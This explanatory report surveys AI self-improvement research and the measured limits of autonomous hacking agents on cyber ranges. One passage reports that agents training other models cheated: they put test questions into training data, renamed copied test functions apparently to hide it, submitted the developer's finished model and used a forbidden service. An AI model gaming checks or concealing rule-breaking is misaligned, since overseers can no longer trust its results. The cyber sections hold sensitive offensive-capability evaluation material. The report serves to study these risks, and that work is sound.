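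All these systems work on code, where an agent that gets better at its task should also get better at editing itself, unlike an agent that gets better at writing poetry. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore made the improvement procedure itself editable. This included the step that decides what to change, which people had written for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The new system improved about as much as the old one on programming tasks. It also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, and its accuracy on papers it had not seen rose from 0 to 71 per cent.

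The zero is misleading because the original agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. A fairer comparison is with a human-designed reviewer agent, which scored 63 per cent. That falls within the confidence interval for the new system's score, 59 to 75 per cent.

A further experiment tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to a new subject. The original procedure had 50 attempts to produce an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and typically made no gains. Procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics made large gains. They had acquired a lasting memory and a way to track performance between rounds. The original grading agent also scored zero because of the format of its output, so some of what carried over may have been the practice of checking output. *Hyperagents* does not claim to show unbounded or self-accelerating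 improvement.

### A higher ceiling or a better use of the old one?

None of the scaffold searches above changed the underlying model's weights. Someone who believes in design limits can therefore argue that the model could already do everything the final agent did, and that a better scaffold only brought out that ability. On this reading, self-modification is automated elicitation, and a patient enough tester could have found the same limit by hand.

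*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It treats an agent's code and archive as the changing state of one computation, and counts model calls and test results as outside resources. A fixed program with the same resources can simulate a program that rewrites itself, so rewriting adds nothing to what the system can compute in principle. But this limit is too high to be reassuring, because an agent with a loop, a memory and tools can already, in principle, compute anything a computer can.

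The opposing reading is that a capability ceiling is defined for a specific system, here the whole agent. Giving the agent a new scaffold makes it a different system, and if that system completes harder tasks within the same budget, the ceiling has risen.

For an assessor, the disagreement comes down to whether tests of a model in today's scaffolds can set a limit that tomorrow's scaffolds won't exceed. One way to find out is to move an evolved scaffold to other models. Zhang and Hu's team did this with their best SWE-bench agent:

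| Model in the agent | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |

The improved scaffold also helped models that had played no part in its development, so its benefits were not specific to one model, though their size varied. The newer Claude model performed slightly worse than its predecessor in the original scaffold but better in the improved one. A tester who used the original scaffold for both would have reported no progress between them.

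Improvements transferred less evenly between tasks. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The original agent scored 14.2 per cent there, and an agent evolved on Polyglot itself scored 30.7. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, not much better than the original's 20.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents train other models, compared models and scaffolds separately. An untrained model scores 7.5 per cent on average. With OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained models that averaged 19.7 per cent, but with OpenCode, a general-purpose scaffold, the average was only 7.7, so the poor scaffold hid almost all of its ability. Using a good scaffold did not make up for a model's lack of ability, however. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Opus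 4.5 reached 17.1 per cent and Qwen3 Max 7.4.

Plateaus also suggest that the model limits improvement. Zhang and colleagues say that their system is "inherently limited" by its underlying model, and they do not know whether a longer run would have kept improving. New models have since scored much higher. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), models' SWE-bench scores rose from low single digits to near-perfect within two years.

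Part of the measured gain may also come from using more tokens or from luck. An agent that makes several attempts and picks the best will usually use more tokens per task. Picking the best of many agents on a small test also favours agents that scored well by chance. The best Polyglot agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so roughly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark.

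The evidence is consistent with each model having a capability limit that no one can determine by inspecting the model. Testing it with a given scaffold shows only that the limit is at least as high as the score achieved. Training can also build the gains from a scaffold into the weights. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates many practice tasks so that developers can train a model on records of agents working through them. The next model may then need less help from its scaffold.

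### Models that write their own training data

An agent can change its own weights by producing data and fine-tuning on it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) trains a model to do this with a system called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, which is training data based on the passage and, in some cases, settings for the training run. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on this data and tests the copy with questions about the passage, without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to more correct answers.

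The model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after fine-tuning on the passage itself, and 47.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the trained model's self-edits. The model's own data also worked better than data written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Because the weights change, the model can answer questions that it previously needed the passage to answer. But the new facts came from the passage, the reward depended on questions with known answers, and people fixed the form of the update. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rebuilds the scaffold, but SEAL allows only training data and settings.

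### Agents that train other models

PostTrainBench gives an agent more freedom. The agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. It has to find or write training data, choose a method, run the training and hand in a finished model. It is not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the scoring or hand in a different model.

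The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent across four base models and seven benchmarks. The developers' own post-trained versions of those models averaged 51.1 per cent. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, because the base models scored 18.1 per cent without further training when given a few solved examples in the prompt.

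Agents sometimes do better than a model's developers at training it for a narrow task. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on a test of function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly written call to a program. Google's own version scored 67 per cent, but Google was training a general-purpose assistant, while the agent only had to do well on one test. Rank and colleagues also found that every agent relied mainly on ordinary fine-tuning, spending its time adjusting data and settings and rarely trying a different kind of training.

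Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, which averages 4.5 per cent before training. GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 36.5 per cent, closing about four-fifths of the gap to the official version's 44.8 per cent. Opus 4.6 had closed about a third of the gap across all four models. The two fractions are not strictly comparable, but the difference in base models is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

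Some agents raised their scores by breaking the rules. In one round of auditing, a model acting as judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, in which the training data contained test questions or close copies. Opus 4.6 was responsible for 12 of these, in 84 runs. In one case it copied functions from the test and changed only their names, apparently to hide the copying. Another agent gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that it must not use an OpenAI service to generate training data, but used one about four and a half hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in its context. Runs that the judge flagged received the untrained model's score.

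Cheating of this kind is a particular problem for self-improvement, because a loop that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep successful cheats. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested how well language models could spot cheating in records of automated research, and all of them missed some. The paper adds that developers use the same automatic checks to reward agents in training, so an undetected cheat can teach the next model to cheat. A partial remedy is to score each new version on a test the agent cannot see, as a system called AIDE² does before it keeps a rewrite of itself.

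### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Companies that develop AI already use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it does not translate to real training runs.

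A test by METR shows how much the starting point matters. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. By METR's very rough estimate, people need $2,500 worth of work for each further one per cent of speed, so $10,000 would buy about four per cent.

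*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly and cheaply, but people still have to pick the fruit it can't reach. On this view, we should expect the same kind of agent to achieve large gains on fresh code, such as a factor of 52, and very small gains on well-worked code.

In a larger project, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between a poor result and the ideal one in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

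Choosing what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20 per cent of the time.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, though the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Higher output per person doesn't speed up the whole process by the same factor. Anthropic's engineers now merge code faster than their colleagues can review it, so review has become a bottleneck.

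Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. Two of them work at METR, and METR (2026) says in a note on the paper that it needs the answer to forecast how capable AI systems will become. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its condition is:

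return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The *return to research* is the long-run percentage improvement in algorithms from one per cent more research effort. The paper estimates it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, which means the index rises 6.5 points when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The condition therefore holds if each index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

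To see how close this is, the paper takes the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spreads it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so the gain is about 9 per cent per point. The feedback is too weak on these figures to sustain an acceleration, and the true gain is probably smaller. But Cunningham and colleagues think it has been growing.

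The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms as a whole improve tenfold each year, not threefold. At that rate, if research effort grew no faster than the paper assumes, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the strength of the feedback is uncertain than that it is safely below the threshold.

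Even feedback that passed the threshold could fade. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost 1 unit each, and AI can improve only one. If that step becomes ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, and further gains in that step can't bring it below 1. The paper calls such a burst of progress a "growth spurt". It could also end because of a shortage of computing power for experiments, good data or people with the judgement to choose between ideas.

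An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and making algorithms faster, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

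## How far can a hacking agent improve itself?

Hacking should be one of the easiest fields for self-improvement, because a computer can check much of the work. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could gain from a small amount of computing in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study led from Princeton University. The attacker had eight GPU-hours, equivalent to running one H100 chip for eight hours, and no help from people, outside documents or a stronger model.

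### Why security suits self-improvement

An agent can learn by trial and error only if it has a *verifier*, a signal that reliably shows whether an attempt succeeded. Wei and colleagues argue that security tasks usually provide one. An intruder who breaks a code can read the message, and one who breaks into a database can see its records. Attackers can also afford many failures, because a single success may pay for all of them. Criminals take an estimated billion dollars or more a year from victims through ransomware alone.

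The Princeton study goes further and says that security tasks inherently have perfect verifiers. This is true of capture-the-flag puzzles, where the hidden string is either right or wrong, but flaws in real software are harder to check. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a Xiaomi model, describes using reinforcement learning to train agents to find an input that triggers a given, known flaw in a program. A large program can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash doesn't prove that the agent triggered the right flaw. One common check accepts an input if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one. This check rejects correct inputs when the repair was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions can also make its result wrong.

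A verifier's false passes do the most damage when real successes are rare. Suppose an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier wrongly passes one failure in 100. A thousand attempts will then produce about one real success and ten false ones, and an agent that trains on everything that passes will learn mostly from its failures.

### Five things an attacker can vary

Wei and colleagues list five ways to improve a hacking agent using only the feedback it gets from its own attempts.

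| What the attacker varies | What happens | When the computing takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The same agent starts again from the beginning | During the attack |
| Rounds of interaction | Each attempt may take more steps | During the attack |
| Prompt | The model revises its instructions after each failure | During the attack |
| Self-training | The attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful practice runs | Before the attack |
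| Workflow | The model redesigns its scaffold and keeps the version that does best in practice | Before the attack |

They tested these methods on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model, in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag puzzles. They varied the number of attempts and rounds on the InterCode CTF, NYU CTF and Cybench puzzle collections. They tested the other three methods only on InterCode, whose puzzles come from a competition for high-school students. After removing ten unsolvable puzzles, they used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the test.

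### What eight GPU-hours bought

With 20 rounds per attempt, the original agent solved 58 per cent of the test puzzles on an average attempt. After eight GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, this rose to above 81 per cent, a relative increase of more than 40 per cent, or about eight more puzzles out of 36.

The comparison overstates the improvement, because the baseline is the success rate of a single attempt, while the higher figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. It is fairer to compare methods using the same amount of compute. Eight GPU-hours allowed up to 33 plain attempts, or up to 15 attempts with the prompt revised after each failure. Revising the prompt still worked better. An assessor who reports only pass@k for an unchanged agent will therefore underestimate an attacker who uses even this simple method.

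Longer attempts helped less. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and on a single attempt it gained nothing from more than 40 rounds. Adding attempts and adding rounds both brought diminishing returns.

For self-training, the team ran the agent once on the practice puzzles, collected its 33 successful runs and fine-tuned the model on them. After five passes through this data, the model did better than the original on the test puzzles at every number of attempts. After ten passes, it was more likely to solve a practice puzzle on the first try, but its attempts were more alike, so it did worse when allowed many of them. Yue and his colleagues found a similar trade-off with reinforcement learning in their mathematics experiments.

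In the workflow search, the same model redesigned its own scaffold and found better versions. But its only guide was the average score on the practice puzzles, and the results varied widely from one version to the next. Each round took about two GPU-hours, so the budget covered only about three rounds.

These results come from an old model and puzzles written for beginners, and no defender was watching for the agent or responding to it. The test was also so small that a single puzzle was worth almost three percentage points. The study does show that very cheap improvements can make a model's fixed score outdated, but it can't show how much a stronger model would gain on harder targets. The team also didn't allow outside help, which a real attacker would probably use.

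### When a failed attempt changes the target

An environment is *non-stateful* if the attacker can reset it or work on identical copies. Someone analysing a program on his own computer can fail a thousand times and start each new attempt from the same place. An attacker cannot reset a *stateful* environment, so a failed attempt changes what the attacker can do next. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords.

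Suppose each independent attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. Ten attempts then succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the target allows only one attempt, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

Wei and colleagues treat a stateful target as one that allows exactly one attempt. Many real targets probably fall somewhere between that and unlimited attempts. Suppose the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the attacker gets three independent attempts before being locked out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent. If each failure alerts the defenders and halves the chance of the next attempt, ten attempts give only about 19 per cent, and further attempts add almost nothing.

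Limiting attempts protects each target but does less to stop an attacker who will settle for any of them. An attacker who tries once at each of ten similar organisations, with an independent 10 per cent chance at each, again has a 65 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

An attacker with only one attempt can't retry or revise the prompt between attempts. He has to improve the agent beforehand or let its one attempt run longer, with no way to undo a bad step. Preparation used most of the Princeton compute budget. Self-training took 7.1 GPU-hours: 1.7 to collect successful runs, 4.3 to fine-tune the agent and 1.1 for the final test. With so little compute, the gains were larger in the non-stateful setting.

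### Stronger models and real flaws

Later experiments found large gains in much stronger models working on flaws in real software. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a program's source code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did on 200 of these tasks.

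| Method | Agent runs used | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 200 | 23.5% |
| Eight independent attempts | 1,600 | 63.0% |
| Up to eight attempts, with notes on earlier failures | 753 | 77.0% |
| Up to eight attempts, with notes and a trained planner | 560 | 84.5% |

Eight independent attempts per task solved 63 per cent of the tasks, but would have solved 88 per cent if every task had been equally hard. The result was lower partly because some tasks were much harder than others and partly because the agent kept returning to the same ideas. On one task, all eight attempts were minor variations on a single approach. Notes on what had already failed helped the agent try something different. Comparing the number of runs exaggerates how much efficiency the notes added, though, because the agents with notes stopped once they had solved a task, while the independent attempts always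 used all eight runs.

The planner is a smaller model that writes a short plan for GPT-5.5 to follow. Du and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples from other agents' runs, then used reinforcement learning on 260 separate tasks, with partial credit for steps such as locating the flawed code. With the planner, GPT-5.5 solved 47 per cent of the test tasks at the first attempt, twice as many as without it. The reinforcement learning had used only runs by a weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, but the planner improved GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 as well. Simply having a plan probably doesn't explain the gain, since plans from an untrained planner raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate by only half a percentage point in a separate test.

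This was a much larger effort than the Princeton experiment, since one pass through the training tasks required 4,160 agent runs. It also gave the agent information that someone looking for an unknown flaw would not have. The agent had a description of the flaw, and the verifier tested each answer on a repaired version of the program, which exists only after somebody has found and fixed the flaw. Even this verifier was imperfect, since the benchmark's own solution failed the check on three of the tasks.

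CyberGym is also non-stateful, because the agent works on a copy of the program and can fail as often as its time allows. The experiment therefore shows that the gains persist in stronger models when a failed attempt only uses up computation, but it does not test whether they carry over to a live network.

### Adapting to one target and improving for good

An agent *adapts* when it gets better at dealing with its current target. It has made a *lasting improvement* if it would also do better against a new target without its notes on the old one. In Du and colleagues' system, the notes record facts that are of little use against other targets, such as where the flaw is in a particular program. The planner's weights retain what it learned about investigating flaws in general.

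The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that improvement over repeated attempts at one task is not evidence that stored experience helps with new tasks, and that some of the improvement may come from making more attempts. Comparing first attempts on unseen tasks avoids both problems. GPT-5.5's rise from 23.5 to 47 per cent was measured this way, but its further rise to 84.5 per cent was measured over later attempts.

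An agent can adapt a great deal to one target. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that diagnoses each failed attempt and rewrites its scaffold before trying the same target again. They tested it with four open models on capture-the-flag puzzles, simulated intrusions and known flaws in real software. With at most 16 runs per target, the share of targets it solved was on average 13.6 percentage points higher than the unchanged agent's share after 16 attempts. The unchanged agent had gained only 1.4 points between its fourth and sixteenth attempts, so more attempts alone would probably not have closed the gap. After three rounds of revising its scaffold, the agent solved one puzzle that only about 45 of 1,096 competing teams had solved.

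Fan and colleagues did not study whether a scaffold evolved for one target helps with another, but they did test a different method, which keeps a written playbook of lessons. Kimi K2.5 solved 34.4 per cent of the NYU puzzles with one playbook shared across all targets and 43.2 per cent with a separate playbook for each. The separate playbooks had the advantage of more attempts, but the result still suggests that lessons from one puzzle often help little with another.

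*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam et al., 2026) also found little benefit from stored lessons. It reanalysed 180 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 security puzzles with different amounts of written guidance. The model succeeded in 77.8 per cent of runs with no guidance, 82.2 per cent with lessons from earlier sessions, and 86.7 per cent with those lessons plus a large set of human-written templates and other guidance. None of the differences was statistically significant. On one puzzle, the lessons seem to have led the agent to use an unsuitable technique, but there were only three runs per condition.

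They suggest that stored guidance adds little when an agent's tools already give fast, precise feedback. They acknowledge that the puzzles may also have been too easy to leave much room for improvement. With so few runs, the true gain from the full set of guidance could be anywhere from zero to more than 20 points.

*SelfOp* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that written lessons can last. Its system improves a set of instruction files that the agent consults on every task, without changing the model's weights or scaffold. After each batch of practice tasks, the same model draws lessons from the successes and failures, groups similar ones, and keeps those that enough of the tasks support. An earlier version without this filter often adopted contradictory advice, such as to search more widely and to commit to one path.

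The agents practised on fewer than 200 CyberGym tasks and were tested on others they had not seen. GPT-5.4's score rose from 49 to 67.5 per cent, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 38 to 55 per cent. The practice stage used published descriptions and fixes of the flaws, so the agents did not learn from their own attempts alone. GPT-5.4 mini's improvement levelled off after it reached 55 per cent in eight rounds of revision, and its best score in later rounds was only one task higher out of 80.

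Lessons probably carried over better in this experiment because all the tasks were of the same kind, whereas Fan and colleagues' targets needed many different techniques. An agent that practises on one kind of flaw may therefore get much better at finding similar flaws but no better at carrying out a whole intrusion. Designers are trying to make stored experience more general. *Co-RedTeam* (2026), for example, describes an agent that keeps separate long-term memories for patterns of flaws, overall strategies and specific technical actions.

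Training stores the improvement in the model's weights. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 486 successful runs and gained up to 9.9 percentage points on three collections of puzzles. This wasn't pure self-improvement, because other models produced the runs, sometimes with hints from published solutions. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) adds that a model trained only to imitate a stronger model's successes may be unable to handle situations those examples don't cover. It proposes following imitation with reinforcement learning, so that the model practises recovering from its own dead ends.

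Developers can do this kind of training on a far larger scale than most attackers can. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, a public source supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws for it.

An agent can pass on a lasting improvement through instruction files, without any training. In Ullah and colleagues' experiment, files written by GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4 mini's score to 65 per cent, ten points higher than the smaller model scored with its own files.

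## Have the ceilings reported for autonomous cyber agents held?

Larger budgets, further training and stored lessons can all take an agent past a measured limit. Since 2025, several organisations have published limits on what hacking agents can do, and later tests show which have lasted. Agents have passed most of the limits on long attacks against undefended networks. The remaining limits mostly concern targets that are strongly protected or monitored by people for intruders.

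### Single tasks and whole operations

Irregular, the company that tested larger budgets alongside AISI, keeps a private set of tasks that each test one hacking skill. The hardest can require a model to combine several flaws or work out an undocumented network protocol. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models scored close to zero on these until mid-2025 and about 60 per cent by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data and improved scaffolds and tools. The scaffolds changed along with the models, so the figures don't separate their effects.

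Scores on Cybench, the public puzzle collection, rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025. This rise is weaker evidence, because the solutions may have been in the models' training data and some of the scores cover only part of the collection.

Irregular still found that models could not carry out a whole intrusion by themselves. Over thousands of actions, they drifted from their plan, lost track of what they had learned about the network as their context filled up, and failed to abandon approaches that weren't working. They often wrote the right command for the immediate task but could not work out what to try next when something blocked them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a test made up of whole operations, describes the same weakness. Models that did well on individual tasks often failed when they had to put those tasks in sequence or fix their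 own errors.

Both accounts describe how models behaved, but neither explains why a better-trained model or a better scaffold would fail in the same way. Irregular said it was "cautious about treating these limitations as stable security assumptions". It later reported that models could chain single tasks into full operations, and its example in *Introducing SOLVE+* is a swarm of autonomous agents that kept up an intrusion for several days.

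### A "distinct capability ceiling"

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory made a stronger claim in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested models on Cybench and reported "a distinct capability ceiling". The models quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long-range planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The models tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they rarely corrected their errors or changed their approach.

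The team used PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated environments, to test complete attacks. In the simplest environments, the agent faces one machine with a known flaw. In others, flawed machines are mixed in with sound ones, or the agent must break into one machine before it can reach the next. In the last group, an up-to-date firewall protects a flawed web application by filtering out suspicious requests. Each model had five attempts at each challenge.

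The best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved ten of the 17 single-machine challenges. Many agents that could exploit a flaw in isolation did worse when they first had to find which of several machines had it. No agent completed the longest chain, which combined three known flaws across two connected networks. A few broke into the first machine but then failed to use what they had found there or lost track of the overall goal.

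Liu and colleagues blamed weak strategic planning, but their set-up probably contributed. They stopped each attempt after 80 steps on single machines and 150 on everything else, and a low cap hurts long attacks most. Irregular had allowed 1,000 turns in its work on larger budgets. Liu and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger hacking model that Anthropic had released in November 2025. Other testers were getting much further on the same collection, Cybench, where the scores that Irregular cites had already reached 82 per cent by then.

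Their claim about firewalls is doubtful for another reason. They write that no model succeeded against any of the three firewalls, but their results table gives three models a score of 0.333. Under their scoring rule, this means one success out of three, and those models' overall scores add up only if these points are included. Other scores in the table imply partial credit, so 0.333 may not represent a complete success. Either way, the data do not clearly support the claim that agents "universally fail" against such defences.

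### Two networks without defenders

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which testers can safely run attacks with many steps. AISI has used two to compare successive models. One, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An agent that starts with initial access needs 32 steps to take over the whole network. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

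In March 2026, AISI published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step.

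AISI estimated that the first 22 of the 32 steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, so completing them is further from finishing than the step count suggests. The last ten steps would take about 8 hours, or roughly three times as long per step. AISI has since put the whole attack at 20 hours without explaining the change. The newer figure is the better one for the whole attack, but the 6 hours can be compared only with the original 14.

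The following month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed the attack on the corporate range in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, as many as the best run in the March paper, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily show a weakness with industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems.

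AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so these counts cannot show that the newer version was more reliable, but they do refute a claim that it could not do the task. The two versions presumably shared an architecture, so an assessor who used that architecture and the first version's results to predict what the second could do would have been wrong.

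OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the corporate attack, in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating its model's abilities, some of whom pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5's performance may justify their complaint about Anthropic's publicity, but it also strengthens the evidence that AI models can pass the reported limit, because models from two companies did so in tests run by a government body.

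Open-weight models had not passed it by July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the strongest of them, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the corporate attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long operation. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the model's best performance.

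This limit matters to defenders because an attacker can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it where nobody can monitor it. The limit may not last long, since AISI put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Price is unlikely to deter many attackers, as a run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

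Models also improved faster than AISI's estimates of past progress suggested, though AISI did not offer those estimates as forecasts. In November 2025, it estimated that models' time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend. It could not measure by how much, because its test had become too easy. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

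### A secure network with no planted route

The designers of the first two ranges built in flaws that together formed a route to the goal. For its next series, AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest range in that series, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberate route in. Building it took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

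On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy simulation. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with one further run cut short by an unrelated fault. These results suggest high reliability, unlike the earlier counts out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 75 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

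Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the secured services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Irregular and the Shanghai team had described nearly the opposite, with agents sticking to a failing approach.

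Several features of the test made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, which OpenAI's customers cannot normally arrange. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login details. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was there to respond to alerts.

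In other ways, a real company might be an easier target. Zero Energy was small and newly built, with none of the neglected old equipment that many firms still run. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation.

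AISI says its results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might have helped them succeed faster or at harder tasks. But GPT-6.2 Astra could do worse than 12 out of 12 against a real company, where a security team could notice the agent in its first hour and cut it off.

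### Limits that have held

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and reported two limits in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved every task in vulnerability research and exploitation, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 85 per cent, but in evasion (avoiding detection) it scored 52 per cent, compared with 51 for Sol. It also failed against every fully hardened target, although Irregular concluded that its use in attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

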